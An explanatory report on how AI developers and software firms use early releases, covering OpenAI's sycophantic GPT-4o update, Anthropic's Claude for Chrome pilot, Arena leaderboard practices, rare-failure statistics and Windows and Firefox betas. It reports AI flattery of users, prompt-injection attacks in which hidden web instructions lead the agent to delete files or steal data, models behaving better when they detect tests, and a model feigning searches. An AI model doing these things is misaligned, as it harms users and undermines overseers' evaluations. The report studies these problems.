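In its first account, OpenAI had promised, in general terms, more ways for users to test updates and give direct feedback before release. In its more specific account of 2 May, it said it planned to add "an additional opt-in 'alpha' phase" to testing in some cases, so that interested users could give direct feedback before a launch. It did not say which cases, how many people it would admit, what it would tell them about the new version, when the first alpha would take place, or how much the volunteers' views would count.

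OpenAI made a firmer promise in the same list, committing to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, based on indirect measurements or people's judgement, even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it would announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle.

There is a fair case that volunteers would have caught the flattery. They would have known they were trying something new, and OpenAI would have asked them to describe it in words. People who volunteer to criticise an AI model probably resemble the vocal users who objected at once. The expert testers had also noticed something from conversation alone, and the fault in HH was far from subtle.

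The history of GPT-4o gives reasons for doubt. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which agreed with users less readily. So many people protested that OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some objected that its replacement was cold. A Syracuse University researcher cited by The Decoder found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts examined from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Enthusiasts like these are the sort of people who might join an alpha, and some would have welcomed HH.

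Volunteers would also have noticed the flattery more easily than the harm it could do. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an alpha with a few hundred members would probably include no such users. Most volunteers would have found HH irritating, and might well have missed a milder case such as GG, which the public had largely tolerated.

Even a clear complaint from the volunteers might not have changed the decision. OpenAI already had a warning from people whose judgement it trusted, and it gave more weight to the A/B test. An alpha would have produced more written opinion, the kind of evidence OpenAI had just discounted. It could have made a difference if complaints from hundreds of volunteers were harder to dismiss than the unease of a few colleagues, or if OpenAI had already adopted its new rule about blocking launches. The rule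 seems the more important reform, because a company that follows it can act on the impressions it already has.

As of October 2026, no alpha of the kind OpenAI described appears to be on the public record, though there are traces of other alphas. In September 2025 TestingCatalog, a site that covers unreleased software, reported that a group of "Alpha models", including a new version of ChatGPT's agent, had appeared in ChatGPT's menu. The release seemed accidental, and OpenAI quickly withdrew it. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a help page from the summer of 2026, says that earlier "alpha access" does not guarantee organisations a place in the preview, so OpenAI had run some kind of alpha with organisations. Nobody could volunteer for the preview, and it did not include ChatGPT, where the flattery had appeared. OpenAI may have run small opt-in tests without announcing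 them. Among publicly known programmes, Meta's invitation to users of Muse in September 2026 is closer to OpenAI's description than anything OpenAI has documented.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 gives less than a third as many sycophantic replies as earlier versions. It also reports that OpenAI has worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new way to evaluate how a model handles a user in distress. But the pressure from usage figures continued. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley told employees in October 2025 that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

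### Claude for Chrome: a pilot built around a known danger

Anthropic's early release of Claude for Chrome, four months after the GPT-4o update, was very different. Anthropic limited access because it already knew what was likely to go wrong. The extension lets Anthropic's model, Claude, read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model obeys them as though they came from the user. A successful attack could delete someone's files, steal their data or spend their money.

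Anthropic opened the pilot on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to Max, its plan for heavy users. Subscribers could apply through a waiting list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) reported that Max cost $100 or $200 a month and that the pilot was meant to develop better security practices.

Anthropic's own employees had used the extension for calendars, emails and expense reports before then. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* also describes deliberate attacks on the extension, with 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. Without new safeguards, a substantial minority of the attacks succeeded. The safeguards cut that rate by about half and stopped every attack in a small separate set that used browser-specific tricks. All of these tests used the riskier mode, in which Claude asks the user for permission less often.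 Anthropic acknowledged that the remaining success rate was too high for general release.

This kind of measurement avoids the trouble with GPT-4o because it doesn't depend on whether people like the result of an attack. The tester checks whether Claude deleted the email. The company also had the figure before it let in any outsiders, and published it with the invitation.

Anthropic wanted the pilot to show what its own staff could not invent, including the requests people make, the sites they visit, and the form malicious content takes in practice. It planned to use this information to improve its classifiers (programs that look for suspicious instructions), train Claude to recognise new attacks, and design better permission controls. It did not announce what it would count or how it would detect hidden attacks. Victims of a prompt injection may not notice it, so a pilot that relied on users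 to report attacks would miss the most successful ones.

Anthropic's limits on the pilot made it safer but less informative. It asked for users who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing critical or sensitive. It blocked financial sites and some other risky categories, and advised users to avoid legal and medical ones. These limits were sensible, but they steered the pilot away from the situations where an attack would do the most harm. Criminals also have much less reason to design an attack for a product with 1,000 users than for one with a million, so a pilot with few or no attacks would be only weak evidence that the product is safe at the larger size.

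Anthropic set general conditions for expansion. It would admit more people as it developed stronger safeguards and gained confidence, and before making the extension widely available it wanted to bring the success rates of attacks "much closer to zero". It did not name a figure that would be low enough. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) record how quickly it then moved:

| Date in 2025 | Who had access |
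|---|---|
| 26 August | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| 16 September | 10,000 Max subscribers |
| 29 September | Everyone else on the Max waiting list |
| 24 November | All Max subscribers |
| 18 December | All paying subscribers |

The first tenfold increase came after three weeks. The release notes list new features at each step but no attack results, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic had met its own conditions. In September Anthropic also replaced the underlying model and let Claude work across several tabs. In November it added scheduled tasks and a setting in which the user approves a plan once and Claude carries it out without asking again. The last group to get access therefore received an extension that Anthropic still called a beta, but with a newer model and more freedom to act than the version the first thousand users had tried.

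### Using early exposure to pick a winner

Developers can also show several unfinished versions to the public at once and launch the one that people prefer. Many have done this on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking that companies often cite.

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model a skill score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one model beats the other. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead to slightly more than 51%. The method can estimate how two models compare even if they have never met, as long as a chain of matchups through other models connects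 them, but it assumes that the results are a fair sample.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing had broken this assumption. They analysed data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers, and searched a sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025 for unreleased models under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. A separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. Arena gave each developer its results privately, and the developer could publish the best version without mentioning the others.

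Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete in the ranking, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed voters one of Cohere's models less often than competitors' models.

When a developer tests several versions of a model, each version's score depends partly on luck, because a limited number of people voted on it. The highest score is more likely to be one that benefited from good luck. A developer that publishes the highest score will therefore, on average, report a higher score than if it had tested only one version, even when all the versions are equally good.

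Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model to Arena twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margin of error on the identical copies was about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95% margin, the typical error in one score is about 11 points. By a rough calculation, a developer that submits two identical copies and publishes the better result would then gain about 6 points on average. With 27 copies it would gain an average of about 22 points, which is like winning 53% of votes against an equal opponent. That could move a model up several places where scores are close, but it would not turn a poor model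 into a leading one.

Meta's versions were presumably not identical, and some may really have been better than others. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* allow for real differences and so show larger gains, but the paper inconsistently puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that they had chosen this arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also argued that the benefit disappears as new people vote on the published model, since good luck in the early votes doesn't carry over to later ones. This is true of the part of the benefit that comes from luck. Arena also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies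 overlapped, as expected, and the calculation above likewise shows that a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint that a developer allowed to keep the higher of two scores has an advantage over a developer that gets only one.

The two sides describe much the same practice but disagree about whether it is fair. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. By its account, large companies submit more because they build more. Singh and colleagues answer, in effect, that a rule is of little use to competitors who don't know they can use it. Cohere learned of multiple private tests only after it asked Arena why its model was appearing so rarely.

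Early exposure on Arena also gives developers data, because a company that runs its own model for the site receives every request users send to that model. In Cohere's experiment, testing three versions at once raised its share of the site's requests from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They then trained copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, and that another AI model judges the answers instead of people. Singh and colleagues say that scores on the test have a 98.6% correlation with the public ranking. Their result is therefore decent, though indirect, evidence that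 a developer can train a model to win more votes on Arena without making it much better in general.

Arena defended fitting models to voters in a response quoted by The Decoder, saying that if early testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". But what people prefer in one exchange isn't always good for them. Shortly before the dispute, OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o after learning that user preferences in its own A/B test had been misleading. Arena's voters compare a single pair of replies, much as OpenAI's users did, so a charming answer can beat a more accurate one.

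Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest case of a company choosing a version for its appeal to users. Maverick entered Arena's ranking in second place in April 2025. Arena then established that its users had voted on a different version from the one Meta had released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said that the model, which Meta had named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that others could judge the replies, and added the public version to the ranking as a separate entry.

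An attentive reader could tell from the word "experimental" in the name that this version might be unusual, but not how. Google used the word in its API for models that might change or be removed, whereas Meta used it for a version tuned to please voters. Anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking received a different model from the one voters had ranked.

Arena has since tightened its rules on this point. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires a company that wants an early public score to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the score if the two differ. It also marks the score of any secretly tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, which removes most of the effect of luck on the score. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those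 of versions that a developer abandoned, and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test many versions anonymously, see the results in private and release the one that voters liked best.

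## How many early users it takes to find a rare problem

Ratings, votes and complaints reveal only the faults that early users encounter, and some faults are too rare for a small group to encounter. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves safely in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is answering billions of requests. The size of test needed to find such a fault can be calculated with simple probability.

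### The chance of at least one report

Suppose a model fails in a particular way in a share p of its conversations, and users report a share r of those failures. The chance that any one conversation leads to a report is p multiplied by r, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − pr. If testers hold n conversations, and no conversation affects another, the chance that none of them leads to a report is (1 − pr)^n. The chance that the developer receives at least one report is therefore:

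1 − (1 − pr)^n

When failures are rare, the chance of getting at least one report depends almost entirely on npr, the expected number of reports. The chance is 63% when the expected number is one and 95% when it is three. The developer therefore needs about 3/(pr) conversations for a 95% chance of hearing about a failure.

Medical researchers rearrange the formula in the same way to decide how many patients to enrol. *A pilot study of safety of sulfamethoxazole, trimethoprim and guaifenesin*, a trial of a bronchitis treatment, calculated that it needed just over 48 patients to be 95% sure of seeing a side effect that 6% of patients get.

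If testers hold n conversations, would report every failure, and report none, the model may still fail sometimes, but they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n conversations without a failure, and that chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, used the rule in planning. If none of its 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

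### An invented preview with 5,000 testers

In this invented example, a model has a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Its developer recruits 5,000 testers, who each hold 10 conversations a day for 14 days, for a total of 700,000 conversations.

The testers should encounter the failure about 7 times. If they reported it every time, the developer would almost certainly hear about it. But if they report only one failure in 100, the developer has about a 7% chance of receiving any report, and will probably launch without knowing about the problem. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, people will encounter the failure 1,000 times a day. At the same reporting rate, the developer will receive about ten reports on the first day.

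The testers would need to hold 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of at least one report. That would take them 600 days, while the public would take about seven hours.

A lack of reports from testers is also weak evidence that the model is safe. Since only one failure in 100 is reported, the 700,000 conversations count as 7,000 in the rule of three. The developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 2,300, but a rate just below that would mean some 43,000 failures a day after launch.

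A rate of one report for every 100 failures is plausible, because few users give feedback of any kind. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 programmers at Google who used the company's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the programmers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. This rate doesn't measure r directly, because it covers both good and bad replies, and people may be more likely to rate a bad one. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users. Of those who explained why they had not sent feedback, 35% hadn't known that they could and 27% lacked the time or interest. Preview testers are probably more willing to give feedback, since many joined to help.

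People who monitor drug safety have the same difficulty, because doctors and patients don't report every side effect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests checking a result by multiplying the number of observed cases by up to 10. A developer could do the same with its reports, but this wouldn't reveal a problem that no one had reported.

A single report may not be enough either, since the employee who reads it may take it for a one-off. OpenAI's researchers allowed for this when they searched for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 after its launch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled about 700,000 of the model's replies, coincidentally the same number as in the invented example. They assumed that their search was sure to catch a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared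 at least 10 times. On that assumption, they could be 95% confident of catching anything that happened more often than about once in 35,000 replies. They found nothing new, but a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies would have had only about a 17% chance of appearing at least 10 times.

The formula also treats each of the 700,000 conversations as a separate chance to find the failure. That is reasonable if any user could trigger the failure, but not if it depends on who the user is. If one person in 10,000 is vulnerable to a certain kind of harm, a group of 5,000 testers has only a 39% chance of including one, however many conversations the group holds.

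### When testers use the model differently from the public

Unlike in the examples so far, testers often use a model differently from the public, which can distort a developer's estimate of how often it fails. In another invented example, 1,000 testers hold one conversation each. Ninety per cent use the model for coding and 10% for personal matters, but among the public the split is 60% and 40%. The model never fails at coding, and fails in one personal conversation in 1,000.

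| | Coding | Personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public | 60% | 40% |
| Number of testers | 900 | 100 |
| Failure rate | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Weight given to each tester | 0.67 | 4 |

The overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for testers and 4 in 10,000 for the public. A developer that assumed the public would have the testers' rate would expect only a quarter of the failures that will occur.

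The developer can correct for the difference between its testers and the public by reweighting, as pollsters do when too few young people answer a survey. It divides each group's share of the public by its share of the testers, and counts each tester that many times. Each coder then counts as two-thirds of a person and each personal user as four people. On average, this gives the right rate of 4 in 10,000.

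But the corrected estimate is less precise, because it gives a few people large weights. *weightflow* (2026), a guide to software for weighting surveys, includes the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the loss. The formula calculates the effective sample size, meaning the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise answer. It divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here the weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 2,000 (400 from the coders and 1,600 from the personal users). The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 divided by 2,000, or 500, which is half the number of testers.

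Even that figure is too high in this case. *balance* (2023), which describes another weighting program, warns that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to what is being measured. Here they are related, because the failure occurs only among the people with the largest weights. The developer has 100 testers who could meet the failure, the same number as in a random sample of 250 members of the public, so the effective sample size is about 250.

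Reweighting also can't reveal a failure that no tester met. If a preview includes 100 personal conversations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, there is a 90% chance that none fails and the reweighted estimate is zero. If one does fail, that tester counts four times and the estimated overall failure rate is 4 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimate is right on average but will be badly wrong in any single preview of this size.

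### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting lets each tester represent absent people of the same kind, so it can't account for kinds of users who are missing from the preview entirely. If everyone in the example had been a coder, no weighting could have revealed the failure. Developers create such gaps on purpose, often for good reasons. For instance, Google did not offer one of its image previews in a number of countries, and Anthropic advised the first users of Claude for Chrome to avoid legal and medical sites.

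The correction also assumes that volunteers resemble the other people in their group. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measured how far this can be wrong by asking nearly 30,000 American adults the same questions in 2021. Half belonged to panels recruited from randomly drawn postal addresses. The other half had signed up online, for example through advertisements or websites that offer rewards. The volunteers filled quotas for age, sex, race and education, and Pew weighted everyone's answers in the same way. When checked against 28 facts known from official sources, the volunteers' answers were off by an average of 5.8 percentage points and those of the random panels by 2.6.

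The gap Pew found may be larger than the gap between preview testers and the public. Much of Pew's error seems to have come from people who answered without reading, since 8% of the volunteers said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions. Someone who asks to try a new AI model has less reason to answer that way. But Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) found that choosing the right characteristics to weight by matters more than choosing the right statistical method. A developer usually knows a tester's country, subscription and type of request, but rarely knows how lonely, trusting or patient the tester is, and those traits may have more to do with whether the model harms them.

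Recruiting more volunteers does not solve the problem. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey of about 250,000 Facebook users a week. By May 2021 the survey overstated the share of American adults who had received a first Covid vaccine by 17 points, while a randomly recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by about 4. Kish's formula, which measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, gives the Facebook survey an effective sample size of roughly 170,000 people a week. When Bradley and colleagues also counted bias, they found that in April the survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

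Williams and colleagues made a comparison closer to AI previews when they tested OpenAI's method of forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations. They used some conversations from recent ChatGPT use and others from WildChat, a public collection of chats by people who got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish them. Forecasts based on the ChatGPT conversations were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, and those based on WildChat by 2.44. Some of the difference is probably because the WildChat conversations are older, from 2023 and 2024, but it would also fit with volunteers using a chatbot differently from other people.

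No weighting of a two-week trial can reveal harms that take months to develop, because nobody in the trial has had time to suffer them. When researchers report that a drug caused no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

People also behave differently when they know they are testing something. They try riddles and trick questions, and they may not confide in a model if they think its developer's staff will read the conversation. Their conversations can also look like tests to a model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell real conversations from artificial tests, it mistook about 5% of the real ones for tests. By the researchers' informal reading, many of these came from people trying out what the model could do. Models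 sometimes behave better when they detect a test, so a preview with many curious users could make a model look safer than it will be in ordinary use.

### Finding more failures before launch

The most direct way to correct an unbalanced mix of users is to recruit testers by group. In the example above, a developer needs about 3,000 personal conversations for a 95% chance that at least one fails. If each tester holds one conversation and only 10% of testers use the model for personal matters, it needs 30,000 testers. It needs 7,500 if it recruits in proportion to the public, and 3,000 if it recruits only personal users. To recruit this way, the developer must already suspect which uses cause failures, and the people it recruits are still volunteers.

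When a developer assigns a new version to randomly chosen users, it sees the public's mix of uses, including those it never thought of, from people who didn't volunteer and may not know that anything has changed. Random assignment therefore removes most of the problems that reweighting leaves. But it exposes people to an unfinished model without their agreement, so it suits small updates better than models with dangerous new abilities. The sample also leaves out people who will join only because of the new model. And random assignment doesn't make users more likely to report a problem, or to dislike one, as OpenAI found when its flattering GPT-4o update did well in an A/B test.

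Longer trials are the only way to observe slow harms directly, but they are an inefficient way to find rare ones. Extending the invented preview from 14 days to 28 would raise the chance of a report from 7% to 13%. A trial of several months is also hard to fit into current release schedules, since some previews last only weeks. Unhappy testers may also leave before the trial ends. Nam and colleagues found that programmers whose messages to a coding assistant sounded more frustrated were slightly less likely to be using it a month later, though the link was weak. If chatbot testers behave the same way, those left at the end of a long trial will tend to be the ones who like it most.

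Automatic detection uses programs, usually other AI models, to read conversations and flag failures instead of relying on user reports. This raises r, which was by far the weakest point of the invented preview. The table uses the same failure, which occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It compares the 5,000 testers' conversations with a random 1% of the public's 100 million daily conversations, and assumes the failure is equally common in both.

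| Share of failures noticed | Chance that 5,000 testers reveal the failure in 14 days | Time a random 1% of public use needs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 3 days |
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 14 hours |
| All | 99.9% | 7 hours |

With a good detector, the small preview would probably have been large enough. But if the detector wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 700 false alarms in the preview alongside the 7 real failures. A few people could check those by hand. After launch, the same detector would raise 100,000 false alarms a day.

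Someone must also tell the detector what to look for. Nam and colleagues tried a more open-ended method, in which an AI model judged whether each message a programmer sent sounded pleased or annoyed with the previous reply. It found a signal in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons did, and agreed with human readers 75% of the time. This would help find failures that annoy people, but it would miss false answers that users believe and flattery that they enjoy.

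AI models can also miss problems that people see easily. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took real conversations in which a user had complained about a reply. They had a model rewrite each reply with and without the complaint, then kept the cases where only the version written with the complaint fixed the problem. Another model, acting as judge, preferred the corrected version in 34% of cases when a large model had done the rewriting, and 54% when a small one had. These figures are rough, because the automatic check on which replies were fixed agreed poorly with human readers. In a cleaner experiment, using errors the researchers had planted, the judge was right 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. The judge did worst on faults that a strong model could not find without help, so user reports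 remain valuable for finding them.

Developers can also estimate the risk of failures that nobody has seen yet. Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a harmful reply to each of a set of test requests, including requests that it nearly always refused. The highest probability rose predictably as they added requests, so they could extrapolate to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the public will make, so developers couldn't use coding requests to predict failures in personal conversations.

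Williams and colleagues avoid this weakness by simulating conversations that start from real use, but their predictions can still be far off for a particular fault. One such fault is "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but after launch the rate was 35.2. They attributed the error to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, which engineers can reduce. The rarest failures are harder to deal with. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating a larger share of risky conversations and then correcting for the imbalance.

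## Beta testing of Windows and Firefox: whether testers resembled ordinary users

Ordinary software offers firmer evidence about early users than AI models do, because computers can record crashes automatically and companies can count them the same way before and after launch. Few companies have published such comparisons. *A large-scale comparative study of beta testers and standard users* (2018) argues that companies often take whatever beta testers they can get without checking whether they resemble the intended customers. One company in the 1990s tested a product at a single site and adapted it so closely to that site that it could not sell it to other institutions.

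### The Windows 7 betas

The most detailed public comparison comes from Microsoft. *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software* (Li, Kivett and colleagues, 2011) used data from 2009 and 2010 on 24,000 computers running one pre-release version of Windows 7, 34,000 running a later one, and 1.4 million running the finished product. The owners had all agreed to send Microsoft usage data. Large organisations such as banks and government agencies generally don't send it, so the results describe consumers.

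The researchers counted three kinds of failure during the first seven hours of active use: an application crashing, an application freezing until the user closed it, and the whole system crashing. They left out the 1% of machines with the most failures because some beta machines run automated tests that can fail many times in a few minutes.

They then asked five of Microsoft's reliability experts what might make one computer fail more often than another. The experts named 27 characteristics, and Microsoft had data on 18 of them. The table shows the five most closely related to failure rates in the finished version, and how the beta testers differed on each. Microsoft kept the identity of the two markets secret.

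| Characteristic | Link with failures after release | Beta testers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of applications run | Heaviest users had 2 to 3.5 times as many failures as light users | Ran more |
| Windows installed by the computer's maker | 10% to 48% fewer failures than when users installed it afresh | Fewer had this |
| Living in market A | 31% to 43% fewer failures than the world average | Fewer lived there |
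| 64-bit Windows, usual on newer computers | 10% to 28% fewer failures than 32-bit Windows | Fewer had this |
| Living in market B | More application crashes and freezes, fewer system crashes | More lived there |

The testers differed on all five. Li and colleagues think this is largely because betas attract people who are good with computers and happy to experiment, while most other people get Windows when they buy a new machine. The distribution of the number of applications run stayed within about 5 percentage points of the finished version's in one beta and about 7 in the other. The gap in use of 64-bit Windows was much wider, probably 25 points or more, judging by the researchers' statistical tests. Nearly all the differences pushed towards more failures among testers, so the betas probably made Windows 7 look less reliable than most buyers would find it.

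The betas therefore gave poor forecasts. Microsoft adjusted each beta's failure rates for the bugs it had since fixed, estimating the adjustment from the computers of about 2,000 Windows engineers. The forecasts were still wrong by an average of about 36% for the first version and 89% for the later one. The later forecast was worse even though it drew on more machines and on software closer to the finished product.

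To improve the forecasts, the team used a form of reweighting that Xue, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace Based on Beta Usage*, had developed at Microsoft. It worked in four steps:

1. The team chose the five characteristics in the table, and removed every computer on which the maker had installed Windows. Before a launch, such machines mostly belong to manufacturers testing their own setup process.
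2. An algorithm sorted the remaining users of the finished version into ten types. The commonest type, about 36% of them, ran relatively few applications on 32-bit Windows outside the two markets.
3. The team counted some beta machines more than once, until each type made up the same share of the beta as it did after launch.
4. It calculated the beta's failure rates again from this adjusted group.

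This adjustment removed 78% of the error for the first version and 51% for the later one, or about 59% overall. That works out to a drop in forecast error from 36% to about 8% for the first version, and from 89% to about 44% for the later one. The adjustment was well worth making, but the later version's forecast was still far from accurate.

Microsoft probably could not have improved the adjustment much with the data it had. Adding more characteristics did not improve the forecasts, and dividing users into more than ten types left some types with no testers. Li and colleagues suspected that the age of the computer explained several of their results, but Microsoft did not record it. The first step also limits the uses of the adjusted forecast because it excludes people who bought a computer with Windows already installed, as most Windows users did.

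Li and colleagues write that recruiting Windows testers who matched future customers was impractical for Microsoft, because other companies needed the betas to test their own products and copies spread through file-sharing networks that Microsoft couldn't control. By contrast, an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can decide exactly who gets access.

About 25% of the program components that crashed in market A, and 35% of those in market B, crashed nowhere else in the world, probably because people there used different software. Li and colleagues warn that a company that ranks faults by worldwide totals may overlook these local faults. A beta with few testers in market A is also less likely to reveal the faults specific to that market.

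### How Firefox's testers differed

Mozilla has had similar trouble with its Firefox web browser. In 2010 it sent a short survey to everyone testing Firefox 4, partly to find out which groups were missing. It received more than 30,000 replies, from roughly 7% of its beta users. Slides in Mozilla's *Test Pilot Surveys* show that only about one respondent in 20 was a woman. The share among all testers may have been different, because most of them didn't answer.

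Mozilla also asked some users to share anonymous data about the browser's speed, and fewer than 3% agreed. To look into whether these users resembled the rest, Mozilla could use the few facts Firefox already sent about every user, including their operating system and browser extensions. Beta measurements may therefore come from a group selected twice, since only some people join and only some of those share their data.

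The clearest measured gap between testers and ordinary users was in hardware. WebRender, Firefox's new system for drawing web pages, only worked on certain graphics hardware. Before an experiment with it, the Mozilla analyst tdsmith estimated in *Size WebRender experiment for release 66* that about 2.5% of beta users had suitable hardware, compared with 5% of users of the finished browser. Because the browser can identify the hardware, Mozilla could correct for this gap fairly easily by counting each suitable tester about twice.

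Mozilla went on to work on a more general correction. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenCollective*, a directory of open-source projects, lists a Mozilla project for matching beta users to release users, created in September 2019 and last updated in November 2021. In matching, statisticians usually choose traits likely to affect the result, such as country, hardware and hours of use, and find the most similar beta user for each release user. They then check that the two groups have a similar mix of traits and use the matched testers to predict what will happen after launch. Microsoft's method filled quotas for types of user instead of pairing individuals.

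The directory gives only the project's name and dates. This is evidence that Mozilla took the problem seriously, but not that its correction worked. The Windows study is much stronger evidence because it compared forecasts with what happened. The question was still open in 2024, when *Predicting the Impact of Crashes Across Release Channels* called for more research on how well crashes in one version of Firefox predict problems in the next, more widely used one.

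In a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, staff and contributors listed reasons why crash rates for the beta and finished versions of Firefox might not be comparable. One group might send in more of its crash reports than the other, and ordinary users might leave their browsers open for longer. Suppose a group of 100 testers and a group of 100 ordinary users each have a total of one crash a day, but testers keep Firefox open for four hours a day and ordinary users for ten. Both groups have the same number of crashes per person, but testers have 2.5 crashes per thousand hours and ordinary users have one.

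According to an undated note on Mozilla's wiki, publicity in the press and on social media reliably brought in more testers, but Mozilla had not shown that it could attract the right kinds of people. The writer proposed that Mozilla concentrate on recruiting more testers until it could. A larger group helps find rare faults, but it does not make up for the absence of some kinds of user.

### The Windows update that deleted files

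In October 2018, Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some users' documents and photographs, although volunteer testers had already reported the fault.

The volunteers belonged to the Windows Insider programme, which anyone can join to try unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft divides Insiders into groups called rings, which receive each version at different times. According to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018), the company announced the version on 18 September and gave it to the Slow ring, for more cautious testers, two days later. On 2 October it released the version to the public and, on the same day, to the Release Preview ring, which is normally the last group to test a version before launch. bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* (2018) criticised the company for skipping this final test and reported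 that Insiders had described the fault months before.

The fault came from Microsoft's attempt to act on earlier feedback. Windows lets people move standard folders such as Documents to another place, for example a second drive. After an update in April 2018, some people who had done this complained that it had left an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft added code to the October update to remove the empty copies. Together with another change, this code deleted the original folder even if it still contained files. Someone who had moved Documents to drive D but left old files on drive C lost those files.

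Microsoft stopped the update two days into the rollout. Microsoft's *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018) puts the reports of lost files at "one one-hundredth of one percent" of installations, or one in 10,000. This is probably a minimum, because some people may not have reported their losses or may not yet have noticed them. The staged rollout limited the damage, since only people who clicked "check for updates" had received the new version. At the same rate, 100 million installations would have led to about 10,000 reports. Microsoft gave Insiders a corrected version on 9 October and offered free help with recovering files, though it could not promise success.

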